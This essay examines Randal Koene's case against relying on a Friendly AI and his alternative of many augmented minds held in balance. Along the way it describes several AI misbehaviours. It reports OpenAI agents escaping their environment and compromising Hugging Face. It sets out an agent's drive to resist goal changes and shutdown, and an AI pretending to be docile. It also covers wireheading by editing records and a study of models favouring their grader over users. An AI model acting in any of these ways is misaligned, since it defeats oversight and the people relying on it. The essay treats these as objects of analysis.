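# Randal Koene on AI Risk, Friendly AI and Human Augmentation

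## Who Koene is and what he set out to answer

Randal Koene is a Dutch neuroscientist and neuroengineer who has worked since the 1990s towards whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain's functions on another device closely enough to produce the same mind's abilities and behaviour. In 2011 and 2012 he also entered a dispute about how people can stay safe if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to exceed their own. One camp hoped to build a "friendly" superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, with goals that would stay good for humanity. Koene thought that nobody could count on this. He wanted people to augment their own minds, through brain implants and eventually through emulation, so that they would take part in the advance in intelligence.

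Koene has a master's degree in electrical engineering from Delft, specialising in information theory, and a doctorate in computational neuroscience (the study of the brain through mathematical and computer models) from McGill University, according to Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him in 2014. He then worked at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain, directed the neuroengineering department at Tecnalia, a large private research organisation in Spain, and from 2010 to 2012 was director of analysis at Halcyon Molecular, a nanotechnology company in Silicon Valley. He also founded NeuraLink Co., which predates Elon Musk's company of nearly the same name. With Suzanne Gildert he founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that keeps a roadmap of the research needed for emulation and brings together people who might do it.

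Koene's work began with concerns other than AI. A critic who took live notes for The New Atlantis on one of his talks listed his reasons as the constant threat of human extinction from a variety of sources, the suffering that comes with decline and death, and the fragility of a mind that depends on a single "substrate", the physical stuff it runs on. Koene calls his larger goal a substrate-independent mind, meaning one whose functions can run on more than one kind of hardware. In *Embracing Competitive Balance*, his chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), he counts at least six technological paths to such a mind. He calls whole brain emulation the most conservative because it copies small components without needing a theory of how they produce a mind.

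In the same chapter he writes that he coined "whole brain emulation" in early 2000 to end confusion about "mind uploading", the popular name for moving a person's mind to another substrate. Biographies of him repeat the claim, and the podcast host Nikola Danaylov (2011), in *Randal Koene*, says he coined the term on his own website, MindUploading.org. The credit seems to rest largely on Koene's word, though he was certainly early. In 2007 he took part in the Oxford workshop that led to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which the university's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) produced the following year. He told Muehlhauser that those involved pretty much agreed it was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure and passed over the problem of working out what the parts do.

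### How an emulation would work

The work would begin by mapping the brain's wiring. A machine cuts preserved tissue into ultra-thin slices, an electron microscope photographs each slice, and software traces every nerve fibre from one image to the next. Koene's chapter includes an image whose five-nanometre resolution is fine enough to show the packets of chemical messenger inside a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals another. Ken Hayworth and Jeff Lichtman built one of the slicing machines at Harvard.

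Researchers would also have to record the living brain at work, because Koene thinks neither structural data nor recordings of activity are likely to be enough alone. Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its shape requires a catalogue in which each shape corresponds to exactly one behaviour, and he wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet be certain such a catalogue was possible. Recordings miss whatever the brain did not happen to do while the instruments were running. An experimenter can stimulate the tissue to draw out more of its behaviour, but the brain learns, and heavy stimulation changes the connections under study. Koene therefore wants both kinds of data, so that each can be checked against the other. He points to a 2011 experiment as a precedent, in which Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk recorded electrical activity in a piece of retina, reconstructed its wiring under the electron microscope,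 and found that they could work out the correct functional layout from the wiring.

The next step, which Koene found missing from the Oxford report, is what engineers call system identification. They draw a boundary around a small part of the brain, treat it as a black box, measure the signals that go in and come out, and look for a mathematical function that turns the inputs into the outputs. They have to choose what counts as a signal. Koene compares this to studying an unknown computer chip, where an engineer would track the voltages that stand for ones and zeros and ignore the heat. His working example is Ted Berger's prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Berger models the tissue with a Volterra expansion, which expresses the output as a constant, plus a weighted sum of recent inputs, plus a weighted sum of products of pairs of recent inputs, and so on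 to higher orders. The model includes products because neurons do more than add up their inputs. Fitting it means finding the weights that make its output best match the recorded output.

An emulation would then consist of all these functions, connected as the original parts were and running on other hardware. In 2014 Koene guessed, as "strictly a hunch", that the timing and pattern of neurons' electrical spikes would often provide enough detail, that some places would need deeper measurement, and that nobody would need to map every molecule. He also acknowledged that a basic demonstration had yet to be done. One of the projects he wanted funded would break a small piece of tissue into subsystems, identify each, and show that together they reproduce the function of the whole.

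Biologists have doubted the plan for several reasons. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist with his own chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues, points out that a single synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein and grows and shrinks with learning. Philip Rubin, who wrote the commentary on Koene's chapter, asks how anyone can copy a brain without first knowing what it is for, in a body and among other people. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has called emulation incomputable, arguing that the important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene's reply to Nicolelis is persuasive as far as it goes. He says that much of what the brain does makes it more predictable, for instance through redundant groups of neurons, and that nobody has shown why billions of emulated components could not interact in the same way. Bray's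 point is harder to dismiss. The black-box method lets Koene ignore a protein only if it doesn't affect the signals, and measuring a box for an hour may reveal little about how ten years of learning would change it.

Koene distinguishes emulation from simulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. A simulation draws on statistics. The Blue Brain Project, for example, built its circuits by sampling plausible values from studies of many animals, and its output broadly resembled activity in a rat's brain. The notes to Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud* say the Swiss project ended in 2024. An emulation takes every connection and response from one individual. Koene illustrates the difference with fifty programs that each control the temperature of a dishwasher. Studying how they behave, sampling random lines from each and writing a fifty-first program produces a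 simulation. Rewriting one of the fifty line by line produces an emulation. Both new programs may work, but only the emulation preserves how a particular original worked, which is what matters to a person who hopes to survive being uploaded.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The podcast notes that record the end of Blue Brain also list a simulation of a fruit fly's wiring diagram, connected to a virtual body that walks and grooms itself.

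### The dispute he joined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and perform the range of tasks that people can. If such a machine could also improve its own design, the improved version would be better at making improvements, and the process might reinforce itself. Eden and colleagues trace this idea to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. They define an "intelligence explosion" as a run of such cycles in which each more intelligent generation appears faster than the one before.

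"Take-off" is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater intelligence. A very fast take-off is called hard, and a gradual one is called soft. A soft take-off gives people time to notice mistakes and rivals time to catch up with the leader, while a hard take-off might not leave enough time for either.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Writers in this debate usually express such goals as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. The design problem is then to find a function that gives the highest scores to outcomes people would want, and to make sure the AI keeps that function each time it redesigns itself.

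A successful machine of this kind might end up in charge, creating what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would also qualify. One of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton bears directly on Koene's programme. According to the LessWrong post *Economic consequences of AGI*, Bostrom feared that in a society of emulated brains living at subsistence level, efficient minds without art or culture would outcompete all the others, and that only a singleton could prevent this. Koene, who regards competition as inescapable, uses the word more narrowly, for an AGI that acts as sole guardian and has no rivals.

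Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco-area organisation that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Around 2012 it was the main organisation devoted to Friendly AI. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term future until it closed in 2024. Both organisations were open to emulation as a subject. The *FHI Final Report* lists whole brain emulation in its contents alongside AI risk and AI governance, and the Singularity Institute published Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, on how groups of copied emulations might come to act as one. Koene moved in the same circles. *Features*, a list of his talks, includes one at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. He did not speak at that year's Singularity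 Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, and *The future cometh* (2011), a news report on the event, remarked on his absence.

### His statements on AI, in order

Koene has written and spoken a great deal about brains, but only one text sets out his case against relying on Friendly AI in any detail.

The earliest item in his own words is a conference-style abstract, Koene (2011), *Embracing competitive developments*, which appeared on the book project's blog that April. Its few sentences are about universal Darwinism, the claim that variation and selection operate on all kinds of persisting patterns, not only genes. He writes that in such a world a thinking entity above all needs a reward mechanism geared to its survival, and that some entities will learn to modify theirs. Because the abstract doesn't mention AI or friendliness, it is good evidence for the Darwinian premise of his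 later argument but none for the rest.

In December 2011 Koene spoke with Danaylov for about 70 minutes, partly about how mind uploading relates to the "singularity", a radical break in history brought on by accelerating technology. The accessible written version is a question-by-question summary on his organisation's site. It reports him as saying that people should not be bystanders, and that their participation would turn the process into a soft take-off. Because the wording is the summariser's, it is safest to rely on it where it agrees with what Koene published. The two spoke again, and in *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, Danaylov (2012) lists the topics as access to the technology, personal identity and the rights of uploads. He does not list AI risk.

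The 2012 chapter is by far the fullest statement of Koene's views on AI, and he wrote it himself. Its 25 pages also cover life extension, laboratory tools and the purpose of life. The argument about AI appears in one section near the beginning and again near the end, under the heading of existential risk. There he explains why he distrusts the plan for a friendly guardian and describes the "Balance of Intelligence" he prefers, in which many minds of comparable ability keep one another in check. The table of contents of the same book, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, also lists a chapter by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, but the two men did not comment on each other. Rubin's commentary on Koene is about the difficulty of building brains and does not discuss AI risk.

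Although Muehlhauser ran MIRI and had co-written two chapters of the 2012 book, he didn't ask about AI risk when he interviewed Koene for the institute in 2014. He asked about levels of detail, research projects and a date for emulating a fly. The interview is a reliable source for Koene's science, in his own words, but covers nothing else.

Koene returned to the subject of AI on 16 March 2019, when Carboncopies held an online workshop on whether brain emulation would reduce the danger from AI or add to it. Keith Wiley (2019) summarised the workshop in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Wiley was on the Carboncopies board and the workshop's panel, so he knew the material well, but he paraphrases Koene throughout and adds his own opinions. Carboncopies' event page, *AI Safety*, gives the questions in full and links to a transcript and more than five hours of video, so readers can check Wiley's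 account. Koene mostly asked questions that day, and a question he put to a guest is weak evidence of what he believed.

The last item is a video interview for SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Ethics, Challenges, and Future of Whole Brain Emulation & AGI* reproduces the video's description and time stamps but gives no date or quotations. Roughly the first six minutes are about AI, before the conversation turns to mind uploading. The listed subjects are equal access, ownership of data and how present political systems might shape AGI. Friendly AI and take-off are not listed.

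## Why Koene doubts that a Friendly AI can be built

Koene's chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues contains three arguments against relying on a friendly guardian, and his 2011 abstract adds another. He doesn't set any of them out formally, and he leaves some premises unstated. Some of the arguments concern obstacles that might be overcome, since rival developers might learn to cooperate and researchers might find out how to build a Friendly AI. But if Koene is right that a learning machine cannot keep a fixed goal, more time and goodwill would not solve the problem.

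### Getting rivals to cooperate

Koene expected a race. He cites Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who compared AI development to an arms race in which the hope of a military advantage encourages risky research. Russia thoroughly infiltrated the Manhattan Project, he notes, and AI software that needs no special hardware would be easier to copy than a bomb. Leaks might keep the rivals roughly level, but he finds it "not at all reassuring" to depend on that. His argument runs:

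1. A friendly superintelligence protects people only if nobody builds a dangerous one first.
2. To prevent that, every AI project would have to accept oversight, and those already under way would have to stop and change course.
3. Nobody is even attempting this, and a few researchers tempted by exceptional rewards could break any agreement.
4. So people cannot count on a Friendly AI to keep them safe.

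James Miller, who wrote the same book's chapter on the economics of AI, is just as pessimistic about governments. He argues that no body can impose its will on the whole world and that small groups could work in secret. Unlike Koene, he concludes that a charity such as the Singularity Institute might build a beneficial superintelligence itself, or at least make safer lines of research cheaper for everyone else.

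That was roughly MIRI's own plan. In a 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect it to start. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it" by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. Such a team wouldn't need anyone's permission, so Koene's second premise is too strong.

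The team would still have to finish first. Muehlhauser said at the meeting that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which is very different from a system designed for safety from the start. He thought it reasonable to ask how a non-profit could beat the rest of the world. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the problem too big for one team and wanted MIRI to turn it into an academic field on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't picture everyone learning to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Koene's conclusion therefore holds up better than his premise, because MIRI could begin without the world's cooperation but had no convincing account of how it would win the race without a slowdown elsewhere.

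Koene's remark that nobody was attempting a halt is out of date. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined its rival Anthropic in asking for an international regulator. OpenAI's leaders had once sounded much more like Koene. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

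In November 2026 two of those three, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and, in a provision that Koene might like, as human capabilities grow, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported. Altman and Brockman also concede a point close to his: people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. (An AI is "aligned" when it pursues what people intend it to.)

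Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

This is more cooperation than Koene expected but still far less than his argument requires, because one company's proposal doesn't bind every project in the world, and a laboratory outside an agreement could undo it. The purpose is also different. The proposal would hold superintelligence back until people can manage it, whereas the coordination Koene thought impossible was for building a Friendly AI and trusting it.

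### No known method

Koene also says flatly that no one knows how to make a friendly superintelligence. His reasoning comes to this:

1. People should stake their safety on a plan only if somebody has a credible way to carry it out.
2. Nobody has shown how to give a superintelligent, learning machine a fixed utility function, or found one that would reliably lead to a world people want.
3. Even with a good design, the programmers would have to avoid serious bugs, which nobody has managed in software of enormous complexity.
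4. So people should not stake their safety on Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky's chapter in the same volume accepts most of this. He writes that it would be nice if anyone knew how to build a nice AI. He argues that this ignorance isn't deadly if people recognize it, but that wrongly believing a machine will be friendly leads to catastrophe. He describes two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the programmers aim at the wrong thing. For example, idealists might have an AI impose communism because they believe it would make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does.

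His main example of technical failure is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then reward them for producing it. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so every test would go well. Once it is powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its training had led it to classify those as human happiness too.

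Yudkowsky disagrees with Koene about what follows. Calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it. He also responds to the concern about bugs. Engineers had already proved the correctness of chips with 155 million transistors, using a method in which a person chooses the intermediate steps, one program generates the formal proof, and a simpler program checks every line. An AI might verify changes to its own code in a similar way, but Yudkowsky only sketches this idea and says that he won't explore it in detail. Colin Allen, who wrote the commentary on the chapter, compares its advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". Yudkowsky himself thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time, so his view gives little reason to depend on a solution.

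Fourteen years later, Koene's second premise still holds. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its development work. This supports Koene's practical advice to put effort into things people can control and not into a "theoretical optimum" that there may be no feasible way to reach, though it doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

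### Whether a learning machine can keep its goals

Koene's boldest claim is that an AGI that learns and also keeps an unchangeable friendly utility function is "an oxymoron". He gets there as follows:

1. A guardian must be able to learn and adapt, or it will fail when it meets a challenge that its designers didn't foresee.
2. A machine that learns and adapts has an architecture that changes.
3. A utility function inside a changing architecture will change too.
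4. Even a small change can have large effects in time, just as a slight push far from Earth can make an asteroid miss it.
5. So no machine can be both generally superintelligent and permanently friendly.

The trouble is in the third premise, because learning can alter what an agent believes and leave what it wants alone. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with his own chapter in the book, makes this separation part of his definition of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and a probability distribution P, which describes what its actions are likely to cause. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

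expected utility of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Suppose a medical AI's utility function U is 1 for a cured patient and 0 for an uncured one. The AI initially estimates that drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. The expected utility of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.5, so the AI prescribes A. After new trial results, it lowers its estimate for A to 30%. The expected utility of A falls to 0.3, and the AI switches to B. The new information has changed the AI's behaviour without changing U.

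Koene could reply that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code could rewrite U as well. Yudkowsky answers that being able to change U wouldn't give it a motive to do so. He wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. Omohundro makes the more general claim that an agent judges any proposed change by the goals it has at the time. For example, if the owners of a robot built to win at chess tried to make it value draughts too, it would resist because it would expect to play less chess. Similarly, the medical AI would reject an engineer's plan to make it value profit, since it would expect fewer cures. Omohundro allows some exceptions. For instance, an agent very short of resources might delete rarely used parts of its utility function to save the resources needed to store them.

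This reply applies to bad goals as well as good ones. The chess robot would also resist being switched off, and would steal if money helped it win. If the designers get U slightly wrong, the drive Omohundro describes would preserve their mistake.

It also covers only the changes an agent would choose, and Koene was worried about accidents too, such as cosmic radiation flipping a bit in memory. Koene could draw a good argument from Yudkowsky, who says in the 2013 transcript published by Open Philanthropy that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against damaged values. If the medical AI wrongly believes that A works, its patients stay ill and it can notice the error. But if a fault makes it count patients who merely stop complaining as cured, its predictions may all come true while it pursues the wrong thing. Yudkowsky estimated that finding the right goal was only a tenth of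 the work of Friendly AI. (He imagined a fixed higher-level rule from which the machine would work out what to value.) The rest was making sure that the goal still governed the machine after it had improved itself. Still, accidental damage looks like an engineering problem. An agent that wants to keep its goals can store several copies and compare them, and Omohundro expects rational agents to do so.

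Koene has a stronger case if the machines people build don't resemble Omohundro's agent. The number of steps needed to choose perfectly by Omohundro's formula grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With ten possible sensations, ten possible actions and ten moments of choice, it takes about 10²¹ steps, so real systems must approximate. Omohundro thinks they would still protect their goals almost as strongly, but Allen and Wendell Wallach, commenting on his chapter, reply that researchers have learned little from such models about how real intelligence works. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the MIRI meeting, likewise called the standard decision-theory framework a bad one for AI.

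Today's leading systems are neural networks, and nobody writes a utility function into one and seals it off. Training adjusts numerical weights that together hold both what the network knows and how it tends to act, so training meant to improve a skill can also change what the system pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports such a change in versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

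Drift of that kind would fit Koene's third premise, but its possibility doesn't prove that every learning machine must drift, since engineers choose the training process and can stop it. The "oxymoron" claim is therefore wrong as a matter of logic, and the medical AI with its separate U is a counterexample. The claim is much more plausible as a forecast about systems that store their goals and knowledge in the same weights.

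### Minds that rewrite their own rewards

The 2011 abstract by Koene goes further and suggests that a truly general superintelligence may never exist, friendly or otherwise:

1. Some thinking entities will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms.
2. A mind without a fixed purpose rooted in built-in drives may turn nihilistic, and then sink into passivity or end itself.
3. If it does neither, it may still lose out to rivals whose rewards are firmly tied to survival and resources.
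4. So it may be impossible to develop or evolve a truly general superintelligence.

Koene keeps this idea in the chapter but relies on it much less. He now credits it to Suzanne Gildert, his co-founder at Carboncopies, who presented it in a 2010 talk. She reasoned that a superintelligence would discover that the universe has no purpose and that no chain of reasons can justify its goals from the top down, so all outcomes would come to seem equally valuable. Koene calls this an interesting consideration but leaves open "whether or not there truly is such an obstacle", and he treats superintelligent AI as a real danger in the rest of the chapter. He could not fully accept both positions, because if Gildert were right, there would be no superintelligence to fear and much less need to keep up with one.

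Her argument also infers motive from ability, which Yudkowsky objects to. A machine that values cures can prescribe a drug without first establishing that cures are objectively valuable. Koene says much the same about people, whose goals he thinks come from evolved drives and experience, with reason only a tool for reaching them. A narrower version of the worry is harder to dismiss. Omohundro warns that an agent may fool the part of itself that measures success, which researchers call "wireheading". If the medical AI valued the number in its records rather than the cures themselves, it might edit the records.

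If the argument holds, it also applies to altered emulations. Koene acknowledges this in the abstract, where he says that human intelligence may depend on such a finely tuned balance that "most modifications could endanger survival". The chapter borrows Gildert's picture of a landscape with perhaps only a few peaks on which a mind can survive, separated by deep valleys. Yet Koene wants emulation partly as a way to change human minds, "including reward functions".

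Koene's safeguard is that an emulation exposes every operation of the mind it runs. An experimenter could make a small change, watch the results briefly while preserving what the original functions would have produced, and undo the change if it went badly. This is sensible, but a short trial could easily miss a loss of purpose that takes years to develop. Programmers can also test and restore copies of an AI. An emulation's advantage is that it starts with human drives that natural selection has already tested, but it would go on learning, so its values could drift just as Koene says a guardian's would.

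## The alternative: many augmented minds in balance

Koene's own plan doesn't depend on any single mind keeping good goals forever. He wants people to belong to a large population of minds with similar abilities, in which the others can respond when one of them turns dangerous. His chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues starts a long way from AI safety, with a claim about competition throughout the universe, and ends with the advice that people should stop depending on biological brains:

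1. Selection acts everywhere and at every scale.
2. Intelligences that can deliberately adapt to new environments will come to occupy most of the space and time that intelligence occupies.
3. Evolution tuned human minds to one niche on Earth, and to the spread of genes.
4. People care more about the survival of their minds' patterns than about the survival of their genes.
5. So people who want those patterns to last should make their minds substrate-independent.

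### The "theorem" of cosmic dominance

The first premise is universal Darwinism, for which Koene cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His example is a collision between a small, dense asteroid and a large, porous one. If staying in one piece counts as success, the collision has selected one of them. But this process is much weaker than the one that produced eyes and brains. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them. Asteroids have no offspring. Selection does happen "at every scale" if that means only that some things outlast others, but this doesn't show that everything must compete as animals do.

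Koene calls his second premise the "Cosmic Dominance Theorem for Intelligent Species". It holds that the largest share of the space and time that intelligence influences will go to types of intelligence with the "flexibility to adapt to new environmental and circumstantial challenges in a goal-oriented manner".

He reaches this conclusion by imagining a long series of new environments. A body and mind that do well in one may not do well in the next, so each environment eliminates some contenders. Random mutation might eventually produce an intelligence that can live almost anywhere, but an intelligence that can redesign itself on purpose should reach that point much sooner. Suppose a fixed mind has a 90% chance of coping with each new environment and an adaptable one has a 99% chance. After 50 environments, about 0.5% of the fixed minds would be left, compared with about 60% of the adaptable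 ones.

Koene's "theorem" is a reasonable conjecture about a universe that keeps changing unexpectedly, rather than a mathematical theorem. He doesn't define influence or flexibility precisely enough to measure them, and he concludes only that adaptable intelligence is "likely" to dominate sooner. An intelligence that can survive in many environments also won't necessarily fill most of the available space, because a specialist suited to the most common environment could multiply there until it outnumbered every generalist. And adaptability is an advantage only while conditions keep changing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a future in which technology stops advancing, so that one set of practices might remain the best indefinitely.

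### Patterns and genes

Koene takes the pattern of a mind to include both its memories and the person's characteristic way of acquiring, representing and using experience, which also shapes the ideas and causes that the person supports. He says that people celebrate thinkers, artists and builders, and that even when they admire an old family, they admire its social importance and not its DNA. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives another reason to doubt that people mainly value their genes. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm or eggs they could, and most people don't.

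In his 2011 abstract, Koene concludes that people need to "escape the precarious balance" that evolution optimised for the survival of genes. The chapter adds a more immediate reason. A child's densely connected brain adapts easily, while an older brain has strong, stable pathways and is less flexible, even without disease. Somebody who lived to 200 in perfect health might still struggle to take part in a changing society, so Koene thinks longer lives will require augmented minds.

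His "theorem" favors change, but people who care about their patterns want something to stay the same. A mind that rebuilt itself to live in very different conditions might survive for a million years but lose the characteristic outlook that the person wanted to preserve. Substrate independence would make it easier for a pattern to last, for example through backup copies, but the more a mind has to adapt to compete, the less of the original pattern may remain.

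### The Balance of Intelligence

Koene relies on the Balance of Intelligence for safety from other minds, because becoming substrate-independent wouldn't provide it. He suggests that in a system with enough "similarly intelligent adaptive agents", the agents both compete and collaborate as they improve, and the leaders keep their relative strengths. He names this hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

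Koene's example is human society. When he wrote, none of the roughly seven billion people alive could impose their will on all the rest without "rapid counter-action" by others of similar intelligence. He admits that this balance often fails locally and briefly, but says it has repeatedly recovered without a runaway catastrophe. He also acknowledges that he is describing an arms race, in which collaboration holds back the leaders until others catch up.

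The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom points out that even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about it would live on one of the lucky planets and look back on a long run of success. Similarly, if a balance of power had ever failed badly enough to kill everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

Koene calls a "singleton", an AGI without rivals, "a slippery concept" because even a single AGI would contain several competing problem-solving methods. This is a weak objection, since a government also contains rival opinions and can still act as one power, and Bostrom requires only that a singleton have some way of settling its internal disputes. Koene explicitly opposes an AI singleton. The chapter doesn't discuss a world government or a permanent alliance of states, so it is an inference that he would oppose those too.

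### Participants and bystanders

Even a Friendly AI that worked would trouble Koene, because people would live under a "glass ceiling", never able to experience or create things at the level of the dominant intelligence. They might survive only as domesticated animals do, under a more advanced keeper. He compares people who expect to use a superior intelligence for their own purposes to laboratory mice who think the experimenter is their tool.

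Koene proposes that we "merge with our own tools". Implants that connect the brain to machines would gradually take over more of what separate devices do now, until using them felt as natural as moving a hand. Emulation would take this further. Koene thinks the vast majority of people would prefer a future in which they can participate, though he offers no evidence. Someone who would happily live under a kind and competent guardian could accept everything he says about the glass ceiling and not mind living under it.

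Koene also links participation to safety. He told Danaylov in December 2011 that it would make the take-off soft. According to the summary, he supported this with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that there is no singularity for those who are riding the wave. The remark plausibly describes how rapid change would seem to people who were changing with it. But an AI that improved a thousandfold in a week would be just as fast whether or not some people kept up.

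The chapter's better argument is that emulations are less likely to take off abruptly because the human brain didn't evolve to improve itself by building its own successors. That would limit the danger from emulations, but it wouldn't slow down a rival AI. Koene also wonders whether any single system could upset the balance among a large enough pool of agents before it ran short of resources. He is right that self-improvement would need hardware and energy, but he leaves open how much, and that would determine whether the other agents had time to react.

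### What competition might remove

Koene says that the universe has no purpose, so he can't consistently treat winning as proof of worth. Bostrom also argues that winning doesn't prove worth, using the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make their victory good. Koene therefore has to argue on practical grounds that people will need to stay competitive to get whatever they want from the future. Bostrom challenges this in his essay, arguing that staying competitive could make people lose the things they wanted.

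He begins by arguing that uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days, far faster than any economy can grow. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most minds could barely pay for their own existence. Any mind that spent time or money on something unproductive would then fall behind those that didn't.

Suppose two groups of uploads start out the same size. One works all the time and grows by 10% in each round of copying. The other spends some of its time on music and grows by 9%. After 500 rounds, the first group is about 96 times as large as the second. The musicians still exist, and they may never die out if everybody respects their property. Bostrom still counts this as a disaster, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported lives worth living.

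Bostrom describes two ways that competition among uploads might end. In one, minds remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, without friendship, play or art. In the other, uploads start to buy specialised modules that do arithmetic, choose words and manage their affairs better than they can. Those who insist on doing these things for themselves are less efficient, and competition eliminates them. Eventually there might be a complex economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom considers the hope that art and humour would survive because they advertise fitness, as a peacock's tail does. He doubts it, since uploads wouldn't need to attract mates and could hire auditors to certify their abilities.

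Some minds might try to stop this by agreeing to protect leisure and art. Bostrom's argument that only a singleton could succeed goes like this:

1. Preventing every ruthlessly productive mind from arising is impractical, because learning and upgrades produce new kinds of mind, and some people alive today would choose that life.
2. The alternative is to change what pays, for example by taxing outsourced mental work and subsidising minds of the kind people value.
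3. A country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals, and in the long run they would overtake it or force it to give up the policy.
4. Only an authority with no outside competitors could keep the policy going.

Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume either that the bad outcome is the default or that it isn't. But if it is, Koene's balance offers no protection, because all the leading minds could give up music at the same rate and keep their relative strengths. Assadi finds a precedent in the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, so hardly anyone would have chosen this change for humanity as a whole. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

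The case against concentrated power is also strong, and Bostrom makes some of it himself. In the past, when a country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or make it reform. Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* that a singleton would have no such competitor, and that new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt. In his earlier essay, he warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Koene's "rapid counter-action" is valuable for this reason.

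There may be alternatives to both a free-for-all and a single ruler. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or defensive technology so good that a community could ignore its rivals. Bostrom would count some forms of coordination as a singleton, since his definition covers a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. Strong defence is a real alternative. It would suit Koene, because each group could keep its independence without matching everyone else's productivity, but he doesn't discuss it. His chapter gives good reasons to fear an unaccountable guardian, but it doesn't show that competing minds could do without common rules.

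### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich were answering Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among AIs would meet Lewontin's conditions and so favour selfish, power-hungry systems. They reply that the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders decided which dogs could reproduce and often killed those that attacked people, so many breeds became meek and obedient. AI systems are in a similar position as long as people decide which ones to copy, release or withdraw. Commercial competition needn't stop people from selecting for safety. Airlines competed for decades while flying became safer, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it.

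Breeders can also select for aggression, as an army might when designing weapons, so a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An AI that understood the selection process might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this last objection assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument from natural selection was supposed to explain. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

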